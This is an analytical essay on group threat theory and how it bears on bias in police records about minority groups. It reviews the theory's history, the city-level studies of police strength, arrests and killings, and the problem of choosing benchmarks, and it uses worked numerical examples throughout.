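# Group threat theory and bias in police records on minority groups

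## What group threat theory claims, and how a police record is made

Group threat theory is a sociological account of why a dominant group turns hostile to a minority and supports harsh control of it. Its core claim is that hostility grows as members of the dominant group come to believe that the minority endangers their position, whether or not it does. Some writers call it minority threat theory or racial threat theory. Most of the research concerns white and Black Americans, but *Theorizing Racial Discord over Policing Before and After Ferguson* (Weitzer, 2017) also describes the pattern in apartheid South Africa, Israel and Northern Ireland. Criminologists adopted the theory because police carry out much of a state's everyday control. If the theory is right, how often police stop or arrest members of a group depends partly on how threatening other people find that group.

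Suppose a city has two police districts, Northside and Southside, with 10,000 residents each, and one resident in twenty carries illegal drugs in both. Over a year, officers search 1,200 people in Northside and 300 in Southside, picking them more or less at random. One search in twenty turns up drugs, so officers make 60 drug arrests in Northside and 15 in Southside. Although residents of both districts carry drugs at the same rate, the arrest file shows four times as much drug crime in Northside, and a forecasting program trained on the file would predict four times as much there next year.

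Northside's 900 extra searches might have an ordinary cause, such as more people there phoning for help or a street of bars drawing crowds at night. But suppose that Northside is mostly Black, Southside is mostly white, and the city's white majority thinks of Northside as the dangerous part of town. Group threat theory tries to explain how a belief like that leads to extra searches.

### Key, Blumer and the meaning of threat

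The idea began with V. O. Key's (1949) attempt, in *Southern Politics in State and Nation*, to explain why the American South voted so solidly for the Democratic Party and kept so many people from voting. He traced the answer to the "black belt", the plantation counties where Black people made up a large part of the population, in places 80 percent. Whites there ran an economy that depended on Black labour, and their political problem was, in Key's words, "the maintenance of control by a white minority". Whites in the hill counties, where few Black people lived, had much less at stake. So Key expected white voters to be most united, and most influenced by race, where the Black share of the population was highest.

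Key tested his idea on the presidential election of 1928. The Democratic candidate, Al Smith, was a Catholic New Yorker who opposed Prohibition, and Protestant Southerners had strong cultural reasons to desert him. Key reasoned that black-belt whites would stay loyal anyway, because the party protected white rule. Smith won all but five of the 191 majority-Black counties, but only 30 percent of the Southern counties where fewer than one resident in twenty was Black, as Voss recounts in *Backlash Politics*, a chapter of a dissertation on Key's idea and its later history. In 1948, when President Truman's racial policies angered the same voters, the pattern reversed, and counties with more Black residents gave more votes to Strom Thurmond, the segregationist who ran against Truman.

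The threat Key described was real in numerical terms, because Black residents would have taken power in those counties if they had been able to vote. He limited the claim to the South and doubted that it held in Southern cities. Voss points out that places with large Black populations in 1928 also tended to have a history of slavery, cotton farming and wide gaps in income, and Key did not try to separate the effects of these factors.

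Scholars soon dropped those limits. In *The Threat of Proximity*, Voss traces the idea into social psychology, where Gordon Allport in 1954 proposed a general law that prejudice rises with the size of the minority. His evidence for this was Key's book and an unpublished master's thesis. Three years later, Thomas Pettigrew tested the law on school desegregation in Kentucky and Missouri, and named "perceived threat" as the link between a minority's size and hostility toward it. Missouri showed the opposite pattern, since 72.7 percent of the counties with more Black residents had desegregated, compared with 37.8 percent of the heavily white ones. Later writers still cited the study as support, based on its results from rural Kentucky.

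The sociologist Herbert Blumer supplied a better reason for moving from real danger to felt danger. In a five-page essay of 1958 he argued that racial prejudice is a sense of where one's own group ought to stand relative to another, and that theories about individual likes and dislikes miss this. Bobo (1999), in *Prejudice as Group Position*, restates the four feelings that Blumer found in dominant groups:

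1. a feeling of superiority;
2. a belief that the subordinate group is by nature different and alien;
3. a sense of having first claim on certain rights, statuses and resources;
4. a perception that the subordinate group wants a larger share of them.

Blumer thought that feelings of superiority and strangeness can produce aversion, but that prejudice also requires a sense of ownership and a suspicion that others are about to encroach on what the group feels is its own. Without these, a white family that looks down on its Black neighbours may do nothing about it for decades. A group can feel it owns land, jobs, schools, political decisions and places of recreation, as well as prestige and what Blumer called "areas of intimacy and privacy". He saw the source of prejudice in "a felt challenge to this sense of group position".

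Voss and Bobo draw opposite lessons from this shift. Voss thinks it emptied the theory of content, because once threat is whatever people perceive, a researcher need only show that people dislike groups they find threatening, which is close to a truism. Bobo faults the studies that reduce the theory to a head count and treat the size of the minority as the threat itself. Bobo's version is more useful for understanding police records, since a fear can change where police patrol even if it is inaccurate. But it requires researchers to measure perceptions, and Voss is right that for a long time they mostly measured population.

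Blumer's theory does not specify which racial groups are dominant or subordinate. Bobo applies it to how minorities see the majority and one another, and Bobo and Hutchings proposed in *Perceptions of Racial Group Competition* that the more unfairly a group's members feel society treats them, the more readily they see other groups as threats. Weitzer argues that if a formerly subordinate group gains real control of a city, the police should in time become attuned to its interests rather than the formerly dominant group's.

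### Blalock's three threats and his curves

In 1967 the sociologist Hubert Blalock turned the idea into propositions that statisticians could test. His early work on economic discrimination had mostly failed to find the pattern in 88 cities outside the South, and it appeared only when he added 26 Southern ones. *Racial Threat Theory* (Dollar, 2014) describes the three kinds of threat in Blalock's account.

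Economic threat is white workers' belief that minority workers endanger their jobs and wages. Political threat is the fear, strongest among white elites, of losing power. Symbolic threat cuts across class: whites rich and poor come to see non-white people as bound up with crime and other deviance. Blalock himself put the weight on economics and politics and played symbolic threat down, though he allowed that he might have to think again. For policing it is surely the kind with the shortest route to a patrol car, since a person who associates a group with crime does not need to fear for a job or a council seat to want officers on the corner. (The term has a second use. In *Is it all about race*, for instance, symbolic threat means a perceived danger to middle-class norms and values, which sets cultural difference apart from race.)

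Blalock took the relative size of the minority as a necessary indicator of threat, so statistical studies usually came to use the minority share, the percentage of an area's residents who belong to the minority, as a proxy for threat. He expected discrimination to rise nonlinearly with minority share. For economic competition, he predicted that it would rise quickly at first and then flatten, because the first arrivals in a labour market alarm people more than later ones do. *The Power Approach to Intergroup Hostility* (Giles and Evans, 1986) found a similar flattening curve in white Americans' racial attitudes.

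For political threat, Blalock predicted the reverse, a curve that steepens as the minority share grows. He treated a group's power as its resources multiplied by the degree to which it mobilises them. Suppose numbers are the only resource, the minority share is *m*, and the minority mobilises a fraction *u* of its people. Just to match the minority's power, the majority must mobilise a fraction *v* of its own people, where (1 − *m*)*v* = *mu*, so *v* = *u* × *m*/(1 − *m*). At a minority share of 10 percent, the majority must mobilise at 0.11 times the minority's rate. This multiple is 0.25 at 20 percent, 0.67 at 40 percent, and 1 at 50 percent. It rises by 0.14 between 10 and 20 percent, and by 0.33 between 40 and 50 percent. On this view, discrimination is one way for a majority to reduce the effort required, by lowering *u*. Poll taxes and literacy tests are clear examples, and a heavy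 police presence might be another.

Economic inequality affects both curves, in opposite directions. Dollar explains that Blalock expected economic threat to go with high inequality, because employers replace white workers with lower-paid minority workers, which increases competition and keeps the minority poor. Political threat should be greatest where inequality is low, because a minority with money can use it to gain political influence. A study that includes a single measure of inequality as a routine control may therefore be averaging two effects that cancel out.

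A minority that grows large enough becomes harder to control. It elects council members, and perhaps a mayor who appoints the police chief, and white politicians start to seek accommodation with it. On this reasoning, control should rise with the minority share of the population, peak and then fall. Smith and Holmes (2014), in *Police Use of Excessive Force in Minority Communities*, put the expected turning point at about 50 percent, where the minority becomes a majority. Dollar reports evidence for an earlier one, at 25 to 30 percent, where a group can sway decisions without a majority. Court records from four Southern states fit the lower figure. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Racial Divisions and Criminal Justice*, compared how severely different jurisdictions punish similar defendants on similar charges, and found that severity first rises and then falls as the Black share of the population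 increases. A summary from the American Economic Association places the peak at around 30 percent. Within a state, defendants in jurisdictions near the peak were 27 to 54 percent more likely to go to prison or jail than those in racially uniform ones.

Their explanation requires only that voters favour their own group, not that they fear a takeover. If voters prefer harsher punishment for defendants from another group, a rising Black share at first gives white voters more reason to be harsh, and later gives Black voters enough votes to stop them. The explanation concerns punishment after a charge, so it applies to policing only by analogy.

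The theory is now compatible with a curve that flattens, steepens, or rises and then falls, so finding one of these shapes is, by itself, only weak evidence for the theory.

### The chain from population to arrest file

Group threat theory connects the make-up of a city's population to its arrest records through at least five links, each of which could hold or fail independently of the others.

1. Where the minority share is larger, or is growing, members of the dominant group perceive more threat. Surveys can test this by matching people's fears to census figures for the places where they live.
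2. People who perceive more threat want more control: more officers, more searches, longer sentences. Surveys and experiments can test this too.
3. Public demand for control changes what the police have and do. City budgets and deployment orders would show it.
4. Police numbers and tactics change whom officers choose to stop, search and arrest.
5. Those choices change what the files contain about each group.

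Most studies skip the intermediate steps and correlate minority share directly with arrests or police numbers, which Weitzer calls a deficiency of the whole literature. In a simple model where each step affects only the next, the correlation between the first and last steps is the product of the correlations along the way. Five links of 0.5 each, all strong by the standards of social science, give 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The chain could therefore operate and still produce almost no correlation between minority share and arrests. If that correlation is strong, something besides this chain probably connects them.

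A few researchers have measured the perceived threat that, in the theory, links minority population share to policing. Stults and Baumer (2007), in *Racial context and police force size*, found that white residents' fear of crime and perceived economic threat accounted for more than a third of the link between the Black share of a population and the size of its police force. Most of the link is left to other factors, or to perceptions that their questions missed.

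The step from opinion to policy has had the least scrutiny. Duxbury (2021), in *Who Controls Criminal Law?*, criticized threat research for lacking evidence on whether criminal law responds to the majority's political interests in particular. Kent and Jacobs (2005), in *Minority Threat And Police Strength From 1980 To 2000*, offer a way to test this for police numbers. Many American cities have an appointed manager instead of a powerful elected mayor. If frightened voters drive police hiring, cities with managers should hire fewer officers, because managers are not elected.

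Kent and Jacobs also explain why additional officers might affect some groups more than others even if nobody intends it. Officers are few relative to the number of people they watch, and they cannot see inside buildings or know what people are thinking. They therefore rely on what looks out of place and on crude rules of thumb based on the group a person seems to belong to. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to the real or supposed average of the group. For officers, it works best in a white neighbourhood, where a Black pedestrian stands out. In a poor Black neighbourhood, the innocent and the guilty look much alike to a passing patrol, so anyone might be stopped.

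It is also unclear which surroundings shape an official's sense of threat. A prosecutor may not know the county's census figures but does know who comes through the office. *The influence of racial threat and intergroup contact on the incarceration* (2025) therefore replaces the Black share of the population with the Black share of drug defendants, and finds no support for racial threat. The same question applies to police officers, who see a city through the calls they answer and the places they patrol on their shift.

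### Officers as a threatened group

In the theory as described so far, officers carry out other people's wishes. Smith and Holmes set out a variant, which Holmes had been working on since at least 2000, in which the police are a group defending its own position. Officers expect people to obey them. In poor, segregated neighbourhoods they more often meet people who argue or run, and they learn from colleagues' stories which streets are dangerous, until they see everyone there as a potential attacker. Some of the danger is real, since cities with larger Black populations have had more killings of police officers. But officers respond to the place and the group as well as to the individual.

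Weitzer collects survey figures that suggest how far apart police and the public can be. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of nearly 8,000 American officers, 86 percent said that the public does not understand the risks they face or the work they do. Eighty percent of officers, and 92 percent of white officers, thought the country needed no further changes to give Black people equal rights. Among the public, 57 percent of white respondents and 12 percent of Black respondents agreed. These questions do not measure whether officers feel threatened by a minority, so the figures are background to the variant more than proof of it.

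The variant is testable because it predicts a different curve. If officers act for a white majority, harsh policing should ease once Black voters gain control of the city. If officers act on their own fears, that political change should make no difference, so Smith and Holmes expect harsh policing to keep rising in a straight line with the minority share. Weitzer found almost no research on police forces in cities where political control had shifted. He cites a comparison of Washington, then a majority-Black city with a majority-Black police force, and Chicago, where most officers were white. Residents reported similar rates of police stops in both cities, though Black residents of Washington thought much better of their police. The similar stop rates fit the officers-as-group variant, but the two cities differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

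### Rival predictions

The benign neglect hypothesis predicts that police do less where the minority share of the population is high. The sociologists Allen Liska and Mitchell Chamlin argued in 1984 that in segregated cities most victims of minority offenders are also minority members, and that the police and the white public take less interest in their cases. Kent and Jacobs quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson on departments that left Black neighbourhoods largely unpoliced unless something there offended high-status whites. Residents' complaints also fit the prediction. In a 2014 poll cited by Weitzer, 61 percent of Black respondents said their local police did only a fair or poor job of controlling crime, compared with 28 percent of white respondents.

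Threat theorists have partly incorporated the idea that police neglect Black neighbourhoods. They argue that segregation makes whites feel safer by keeping the races apart, so a city needs less control. Kent and Jacobs therefore predict smaller police forces in cities that are both heavily segregated and heavily Black. Few arrests in a Black neighbourhood can thus count as evidence for neglect, or for threat theory if segregation has removed the sense of threat. Smith and Holmes add that an officer can ignore a burglary victim and rough up a teenager on the same street in the same hour. Neglect would then leave too few burglaries in one set of records, and harsh control too many stops in another.

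The simplest alternative to group threat theory is differential offending, the view that groups differ in police records because they differ in the offences they commit. This view does not require a belief in racial differences of character, since poverty, unemployment and broken neighbourhoods produce crime, and American history has concentrated them among Black residents. Three studies try to control for the behaviour of the people policed in order to isolate that of the police. Kent and Jacobs allow that cities with large minority populations may hire more officers in response to real disorder, some of which never reaches the crime statistics, so they include poverty and divorce rates in their analysis. Stolzenberg, D'Alessio and Eitle (2004), in *Multilevel Test of Racial Threat Theory*, start with violent crimes already reported and test whether the offender's race changes the chance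 of an arrest. Smith and Holmes study excessive force because a suspect's behaviour, however dangerous, cannot justify it.

Proponents of contact theory, including Allport, rejected the idea that numbers breed hostility. They held that people from different groups who meet on good terms come to think better of each other, so a larger minority could reduce threat by making such meetings more likely. Knowles, Tropp and Mogami (2021) offer a way to reconcile the two theories. They argue that diversity and residential segregation have both grown, so white Americans increasingly live near concentrated minority populations without meaningful contact, and that the threat comes from this exposure without contact. They therefore expect segregation to feed white fears, whereas Kent and Jacobs expect it to calm them. Segregation cannot have both as its main effect in the same city. The 2025 study of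 drug defendants found no support for contact theory either.

### How a record comes into being

All of these accounts make predictions about police records, which do not all begin the same way. A burglary usually enters the records because a victim finds the door broken and phones the police. The dispatcher logs the call. An officer visits, decides whether a crime took place and which one, and writes a report. If someone identifies a suspect, an arrest may follow, sometimes weeks later. A record that begins this way is call-initiated, and it depends on the judgement of at least two people, the victim and the officer.

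Other records begin with an officer. A patrol car slows beside a young man on a corner; the officer gets out, asks questions, searches his pockets and finds a small bag of cannabis. The stop produces one record, the search may produce another, and the arrest produces a third. The offence also enters the crime figures. If the officer had driven on, it would have gone unrecorded. These are officer-initiated records, which exist because an officer chose to stop, search or arrest someone.

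Kent and Jacobs describe police work on the street as mostly reactive, which is true for reported crime. But the share that is reactive varies enormously by type of offence. The authorities will generally hear of a killing, whatever the local police think of the neighbourhood, because there is a body. The owner of a stolen car needs a police report to claim on the insurance. Assaults are less reliably reported, since many victims know their attacker and some do not want the police involved.

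Police discover most drug offences by looking for them. Buyer and seller both want the deal to go through, possession is easy to hide, and there is no victim to call the police. Residents do complain about open dealing, so some drug arrests start with a call, but the number of recorded drug offences in a district mainly reflects how hard officers looked. In Northside and Southside, that was all it reflected.

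Public-order offences, such as loitering, disorderly conduct and drinking in the street, also depend on the officer's judgement of what counts as an offence. In a drug case the officer decides where to look, but a laboratory can identify the substance. In a disorderly conduct case, four men talking loudly outside a shop could be treated as a nuisance or as having an ordinary conversation, and only the officer writes down what happened. If perceived threat affects police work anywhere, it should affect these offences, because the evidence is the officer's interpretation of the scene.

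Call-initiated records can miss crimes because people who distrust the police may not call them. In a 2015 poll that Weitzer cites, 72 percent of white Americans but only 33 percent of Black Americans said they could always or often trust the police to do right by them and their community. If distrust keeps victims from calling, burglary reports will be low in the same neighbourhoods where recorded stops are high. Police files could then overstate one kind of crime among a group and understate another, and combining the two would not correct either error.

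### Too many compared with what?

Someone who calls a police count biased against a group is saying that it is too high compared with a benchmark, which is an independent quantity such as the number of residents, drivers on the road or offences committed. Most disputes about bias in police records are about the benchmark.

The choice of benchmark affects what a researcher can conclude about Northside and Southside. Northside had 6 drug arrests per 1,000 residents and Southside had 1.5, a fourfold gap. Arrest and census data alone cannot show whether this gap reflects differential offending, because Northside may have more drug users. The number of people carrying drugs, 500 in each district, rules out that explanation. A carrier's risk of arrest was 12 percent in Northside and 3 percent in Southside. In a real city, researchers do not know the number of carriers and have to estimate it from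 surveys, medical data or another source that does not depend on the police.

Many studies of police numbers and arrests use recorded crime to control for actual crime. This works fairly well for murder, but for drugs it is circular, because police usually record a drug offence when they make an arrest. Northside's files contain 60 drug offences and 60 drug arrests, and Southside's contain 15 of each. The ratio of arrests to recorded offences is therefore one in both places, so it doesn't reveal the bias.

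The share of searches that find something, which researchers call the hit rate, also appears unbiased, at 5 percent in each district. This suggests that officers in Northside did not search people on weaker grounds than officers in Southside. Whether the result is discrimination depends on the definition. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) counts both treating people differently because of their race, to a group's disadvantage, and treating people on the basis of some other factor, without adequate justification, in a way that disadvantages a racial group. Even if every officer in Northside searched Black and white pedestrians by the same rule, the order that sent four times as many searches to the district could be discriminatory under the second part of this definition if there was no good reason for it.

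Much of what threat theorists predict is of that second kind, since budgets and deployment orders specify places without mentioning race. A study that compares how one officer treats two people on the same pavement will not detect it. If the chief justifies the order by the number of drug arrests in Northside, he is relying on arrests that the searches produced.

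## Comparisons between cities: police numbers, arrests and killings

Most tests of group threat theory compare whole cities. A researcher gathers census figures, crime counts and police data for a hundred or more of them, and asks whether cities with a larger minority share police more heavily than their crime and poverty would lead one to expect. The usual tool is multiple regression, which fits one equation to all the cities at once:

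officers per 100,000 residents = *a* + *b* × minority share + *c* × recorded crime + *d* × poverty + error

In a regression of cities' police numbers on minority share, recorded crime and poverty, *b* is the number of extra officers associated with each additional percentage point of minority share, among cities with equal recorded crime and poverty. Group threat theory predicts a positive *b*. If differences in offending fully explain the relationship between minority share and police numbers, *b* should be close to zero. Researchers can also use police spending, arrests or people killed by police as the outcome instead of police numbers. For arrests, the benign neglect hypothesis predicts a negative *b*.

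### Police numbers and budgets

The early studies mostly found what the theory predicts. Dollar cites Jackson and Carroll's 1981 comparison of 90 cities outside the South, in which police spending rose with the minority share. In *Minority composition, inequality and the growth of municipal police forces, 1960-71*, Carroll and Jackson (1982) studied 88 such cities and found that only racial composition and racial inequality predicted police force growth when the size of the 1960 force was held constant.

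Kent and Jacobs followed about 125 cities of more than 100,000 people through the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Their model gives each city its own starting level (fixed effects), which removes the influence of anything that stayed the same about a city over the twenty years, such as its region. The estimates therefore come from changes within cities. With a single slope for all three censuses, they found no reliable link between the Black share of the population and police strength. When they let the slope differ by year, they found a link that grew over time. In their preferred model, which used logarithms, the coefficients were 0.15 for 1980 and 0.22 for 2000, so doubling a city's Black share went with about 11 percent more officers in 1980 and 16 percent more in 2000.

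Kent and Jacobs also report that a rise of one standard deviation in the Black share of the population goes with about eighty more officers per 100,000 residents. On their logarithmic scale, that rise is a jump from roughly 16 percent Black to 44 percent, and their published coefficients imply closer to sixty officers. Either number is large compared with the 2001 average of 256. But hardly any city changes that much in twenty years, so these figures extrapolate well beyond what most of these cities experienced.

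The study also tested whether voters' fear leads cities to employ more police. It predicted that cities with an appointed manager, who is less exposed to voters, would have fewer officers, and they had about 35 fewer per 100,000 people. But this fixed-effects estimate relies on cities that gained or lost a manager, and only two did between 1980 and 2000. A model that also compares different cities with each other found fewer officers under managers too, though cities that choose managers may be quieter to begin with. Having a Black mayor made no difference to police numbers, which does not fit well with the idea that control eases once the minority gains political power.

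None of this shows what white residents were thinking. To find out, Stults and Baumer combined police numbers with answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American attitudes. According to *Study examines correlation between race and police force size* (2007), a press summary of their paper, they measured fear in each area by how many white respondents were afraid to walk alone in their neighbourhood at night. Their scale of prejudice included opposition to a close relative marrying a Black person. They also measured perceived economic and political threat, and controlled for the crime rate and the rate of interracial homicide. Fear and perceived economic threat accounted for more than a third of the link between race and police numbers, while prejudice and perceived political threat accounted for none of it.

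An invented example shows what "accounted for" means. Suppose a regression without survey data gives 2.0 extra officers per 100,000 residents for each percentage point of Black share. When the researcher adds white fear to the equation, the coefficient on Black share falls to 1.3. Fear accounts for the difference of 0.7, or 35 percent of the original coefficient. The same figure results if each point of Black share goes with a 0.5-point higher share of white residents who are afraid, and each point of fear goes with 1.4 more officers per 100,000 when Black share is held constant, because 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7.

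The subtraction could give the same result even if fear had no effect on hiring. For example, unreported street robberies might make people afraid and also lead the police chief to ask for more officers. Fear and police numbers would then rise together, and adding fear to the equation would shrink the coefficient. This is a real concern because the survey question asks about walking at night and does not mention race. Measurement error has the opposite effect. Each area has only a modest number of survey answers, which measure fear poorly, so the estimated share of the link that runs through fear is too low. The true figure could therefore be above or below a third.

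I would put more weight on which attitudes mattered than on the exact fraction.

Economic threat mattered and aversion to intermarriage did not. These findings fit Blumer's account of prejudice better than Blalock's emphasis on political threat.

Stults and Baumer also found that areas where a quarter of residents were Black had about 15 percent more police per head than all-white areas. Where the Black share was higher still, police numbers per head levelled off and even declined. This is the evidence for the turning point of 25 to 30 percent.

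Other researchers place the bend elsewhere. Kent and Carmichael (2014), in *Racial Residential Segregation and Social Control*, followed 170 cities from 1980 to 2010 and write that police strength levels off once the Black share of the population reaches about 10 percent. But in their final model, the effect of a Black share of *m* percent is 5.842*m* − 0.035*m*², which peaks at *m* = 5.842 ÷ 0.070, or about 83 percent. The most heavily Black city in their data, Gary, Indiana, was 84 percent Black, so police strength kept rising, ever more slowly, over almost the whole range. This does not support the idea that a minority's growing political power eventually reverses the increase in police.

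Findings on segregation are also mixed. Kent and Jacobs expected segregation to reassure white residents and so reduce police numbers. They found fewer officers in segregated cities with large Black populations and in segregated Southern cities, but their model associates segregation with more officers in non-Southern cities with an average Black share of the population. Stults and Baumer found more officers in more segregated places, and none of their attitude measures explained why. Kent and Carmichael measured segregation as the percentage of Black residents who would have to move for the races to be spread evenly. Police strength rose with segregation until about 88 percent, a level few cities reach. Outside the South, then, the evidence mostly goes against the expected calming effect.

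It is doubtful how widely these findings apply. Dollar cites an earlier comparison of eleven developed nations by Kent and Jacobs, in which only the United States showed a significant link between minority population and police size. Within the United States, the link is strongest for Black residents. Kent and Jacobs found that police numbers rose with the Hispanic share of the population only after that share passed about 25 percent. *A Successive Threat Theory of Police Expenditures* (2020) offers one explanation for such differences, supported by annual data on Chicago from 1893 to 1965: a group seems threatening when it first arrives in a city and less so as it assimilates. If this is right, how fast a group arrives matters more than its size, and sudden migrations such as the Great Migration of Black Southerners are a better test of group threat theory than a group's share of the population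 in the census.

### The trouble with controlling for crime

Neither violent nor property crime rates predicted police numbers in Kent and Jacobs's regressions. Kent and Carmichael found that the overall rate of serious crime did not predict police numbers either, though property crime taken separately did. They conclude that differences in crime are not the main reason why some cities have more police. But crime may lead a city to hire officers, and those officers may reduce crime. These effects push the coefficient on crime in opposite directions, so it can be near zero even when both are strong.

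Recorded crime is also partly a product of police work. Imagine two cities, Easton and Weston, each with 5,000 offences a year per 100,000 residents. Easton has a minority share of 10 percent and 200 officers per 100,000 residents, who record 2,000 of the offences. Weston has a minority share of 40 percent, and its fearful white majority has pushed the council into hiring 300 officers, who record 3,000. Suppose that across the country each extra 1,000 recorded crimes goes with 100 extra officers. In a regression of police numbers on recorded crime and minority share, recorded crime will then account for all of Weston's extra officers and minority share for none, although fear caused the whole difference in police numbers.

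In a different scenario, Weston has 8,000 actual offences, but its residents distrust the police and report few of them, so both cities record 2,000. The council sees the crime on the streets and hires 100 more officers for that reason alone. Because recorded crime is equal, the regression wrongly attributes the difference in police numbers to minority share. Controlling for recorded crime can therefore hide a threat effect or create a false one, and city totals cannot show which has happened.

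Murder counts are largely free of this problem. Kent and Jacobs found that murder did predict police numbers once the rate passed about 16 per 100,000 residents. When they replaced the other crime rates with murder and allowed for segregation, their estimate of the effect of Black share in 2000 fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.22. The estimate was still clearly positive, which is the best sign in the city studies that offending does not explain everything. However, Black share in their data has a correlation of 0.57 with the murder rate and 0.61 with poverty. Because these mostly occur together, the estimate depends heavily on the cities where they do not.

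Measuring officers per resident can make police strength appear to respond to Black share when only the white population has changed. A city of 400,000 people, 100,000 of them Black, with 1,000 officers is 25 percent Black and has 250 officers per 100,000 residents. If 100,000 white residents leave for the suburbs and the number of officers stays the same, the city becomes 33 percent Black and has 333 officers per 100,000. A fixed-effects regression would attribute this one-third rise in police strength to the rise in Black share. Several large Midwestern cities did lose white residents in this way. Kent and Jacobs control for population, but they use a single coefficient for all cities, from those with 100,000 people up to New York, which does little to correct the problem.

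Even if fear did lead a city to hire more police, the chief might put the new officers on traffic duty. Kent and Jacobs concede that voters can elect a mayor who promises more police but cannot observe how the department uses them. Extra officers do tend to make more arrests for minor offences, but researchers need arrest data, not just police numbers, to tell whether those arrests fall mainly on the minority.

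### Arrests

Support for the theory is weaker in comparisons of arrests. Liska and Chamlin, in the 1984 study that Dollar summarises, found that American cities with a larger non-white share had more arrests in total, but that the arrest rate of non-white residents was no higher there. This pattern can arise without any police response to threat. If police everywhere made 60 arrests a year per 1,000 non-white residents and 20 per 1,000 white residents, a city that was 10 percent non-white would have 24 arrests per 1,000 people and a city that was 40 percent non-white would have 36, although officers in both behaved identically. The gap between 60 and 20 might itself result from bias, but if it is the same in every city, comparing cities will not detect it.

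Cureton (2001), in *An Empirical Test of the Social Threat Phenomenon*, avoided the problem of totals by studying the difference between Black and white arrests. He found that this difference was related to the proportion of Black residents, and suggested that white perceptions of threat explain the relationship better than Black residents' conduct does. He used the 1990 census and the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports. Police departments compile those reports, so his measure of conduct has the weakness just described.

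Stolzenberg and colleagues examined which of 145,255 violent incidents known to police in 182 cities in 2000 led to an arrest. Arrest was less likely in cities where the Black share of the population was higher, the opposite of what they had predicted from threat theory. In highly segregated cities, crimes with Black offenders were less likely to end in an arrest. Parker and colleagues, whose 2005 study Dollar also reviews, added measures of racial inequality, Black migration and concentrated disadvantage, and also found lower arrest rates where the Black share was larger. They interpreted this as evidence of benign neglect.

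A low arrest rate can reasonably be read as neglect, but it has other possible causes. Detectives in a city with many shootings have less time for each one. Witnesses who distrust the police keep quiet, and without a witness many assaults don't lead to an arrest. Either could lower the chance of arrest in a heavily Black city even if officers cared about every victim.

Eitle and colleagues (2002), as Legewie and Fagan summarise them in a study of police killings discussed below, found that Black arrest rates in South Carolina counties rose with the amount of crime that Black offenders committed against white victims. The rates did not rise with crimes by Black offenders against Black victims, and measures of political and economic threat made no difference. This pattern is easier to explain if police take crimes against white people more seriously than if detectives are overworked or witnesses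 stay silent. Threat and neglect may then both result from the same priority, since a larger Black share of the population means that more victims are Black.

These findings concern offences that victims or witnesses usually report to the police, so they are weak evidence about records that officers initiate, such as Northside's drug searches. They suggest that arrest files for violent crime may miss a larger share of offending in heavily Black cities than elsewhere, whereas people usually suspect the opposite error.

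### Killings by police

Police records are less likely to omit a killing than a drug deal, but the American government has still counted police killings badly. The FBI's usual count relies on voluntary reports and includes only about a third of the deaths. *Group Threat, Police Officer Diversity and the Deadly Use of Police Force* (Legewie and Fagan, 2016) instead uses Fatal Encounters, a database that volunteers and paid researchers compile from news reports and public records. After removing accidents and domestic murders by off-duty officers, Legewie and Fagan had 3,485 killings between 2013 and 2015. The victim's race was missing in about 30 percent of cases. Two hired coders searched newspapers for it, and where they could not determine it, Legewie and Fagan estimated it from the victim's surname and neighbourhood.

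In the 381 cities covered by Legewie and Fagan's regressions, a larger Black share of the population went with more police killings of Black people, as earlier researchers had found with FBI data from the 1980s. But a city with more Black residents has more Black people whom officers might kill, just as it has more whom they might arrest. When Legewie and Fagan analysed killings per Black resident, neither the Black share nor its recent growth had a reliable effect. They regard this as a challenge to the simplest form of the theory, in which a minority group's numbers alone produce threat.

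Two other measures predicted police killings better. One is the rate at which Black offenders killed white victims. A rise of one standard deviation in this rate was associated with 29 percent more police killings of Black people per Black resident, while the rate of homicides among Black people showed no such association. Neither rate predicted police killings of white people. This pattern resembles the South Carolina result. General violence cannot easily explain it, because the analysis controls for the violent crime rate.

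The other measure is polarization, which is highest when a population is split evenly between two groups. For two groups the index is 4*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the minority's fraction of the population, so a city with a 20 percent minority scores 0.64 and an evenly split one scores 1. Four groups of equal size score 0.75. A one-standard-deviation increase in polarization was associated with 40 percent more killings of Black people, but the estimate per Black resident was smaller and not statistically significant. Legewie and Fagan describe high-scoring cities as those with equal Black and white populations, but a city that is half white and half Hispanic also scores 1, so the index is a loose measure of tension between Black and white residents.

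They also tested whether the make-up of the police force changes these patterns. They measured representation by dividing the Black percentage of officers by the Black percentage of residents, which gave an average of about 0.75. Their coefficients imply that polarization one standard deviation higher goes with 61 percent more killings per Black resident in a department with no Black officers, and 13 percent more where the two percentages are equal. That fits the view of officers as a threatened group, since a mixed force is less likely to see the city as "us" against "them". Representation also weakened the effect of homicides with white victims, though this result was less certain. It remained unclear whether a representative force kills fewer Black people overall.

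The evidence for this moderating role is suggestive at best. Cities that recruit Black officers may also differ in training, leadership or politics, and data from one point in time cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of recruitment. The index is also sensitive to small differences where few Black people live, because a city that is 1 percent Black needs only 2 percent Black officers to score 2. Legewie and Fagan also hold the number of Black arrests constant to compare killings among cities with similar police contact. If threat leads officers to make more arrests, and more arrests lead to more deaths, this control removes part of the effect they were testing for.

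Later research has moved away from minority share as a predictor. Lee, Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *Racism and racial disparities in firearm violence*, reviewed 39 studies published up to 2025 and found only five on shootings by police. All five use segregation as a predictor, and three draw on threat theory. Across 69 of the largest American cities, the gap between Black and white rates of fatal police shootings was wider where segregation was greater. If segregation calmed white fears and so reduced control, the gap should have been narrower in those cities. Segregation might still reassure white voters while making officers more fearful of the neighbourhoods they patrol, and Lee and colleagues favour a similar interpretation. The obvious alternative explanation is that violence is concentrated in segregated areas. Comparisons of places at one point in time, which make up most of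 the research they reviewed, are poorly suited to ruling this out.

### What the reviews conclude

Criminologists have published nearly a hundred studies that use racial composition as a proxy for threat. Dollar concluded in 2014 that they largely support the theory for police budgets and the death penalty, but contradict one another on arrests and sentencing. She suggested that the results differ because of publicity. Politicians campaign on police budgets and executions, whereas arrests take place inside a bureaucracy, where voters have less influence. An explanation less favorable to the theory is that white flight and unreported crime may produce the same pattern as threat, and do so most easily in studies of police numbers.

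Counting studies for and against also exaggerates how much independent evidence there is. Kent and Jacobs, like Kent and Carmichael, studied American cities with more than 100,000 residents in 1980, using the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Both found that police numbers rise with the Black share of the population, but these findings are only partly independent because they come from the same cities.

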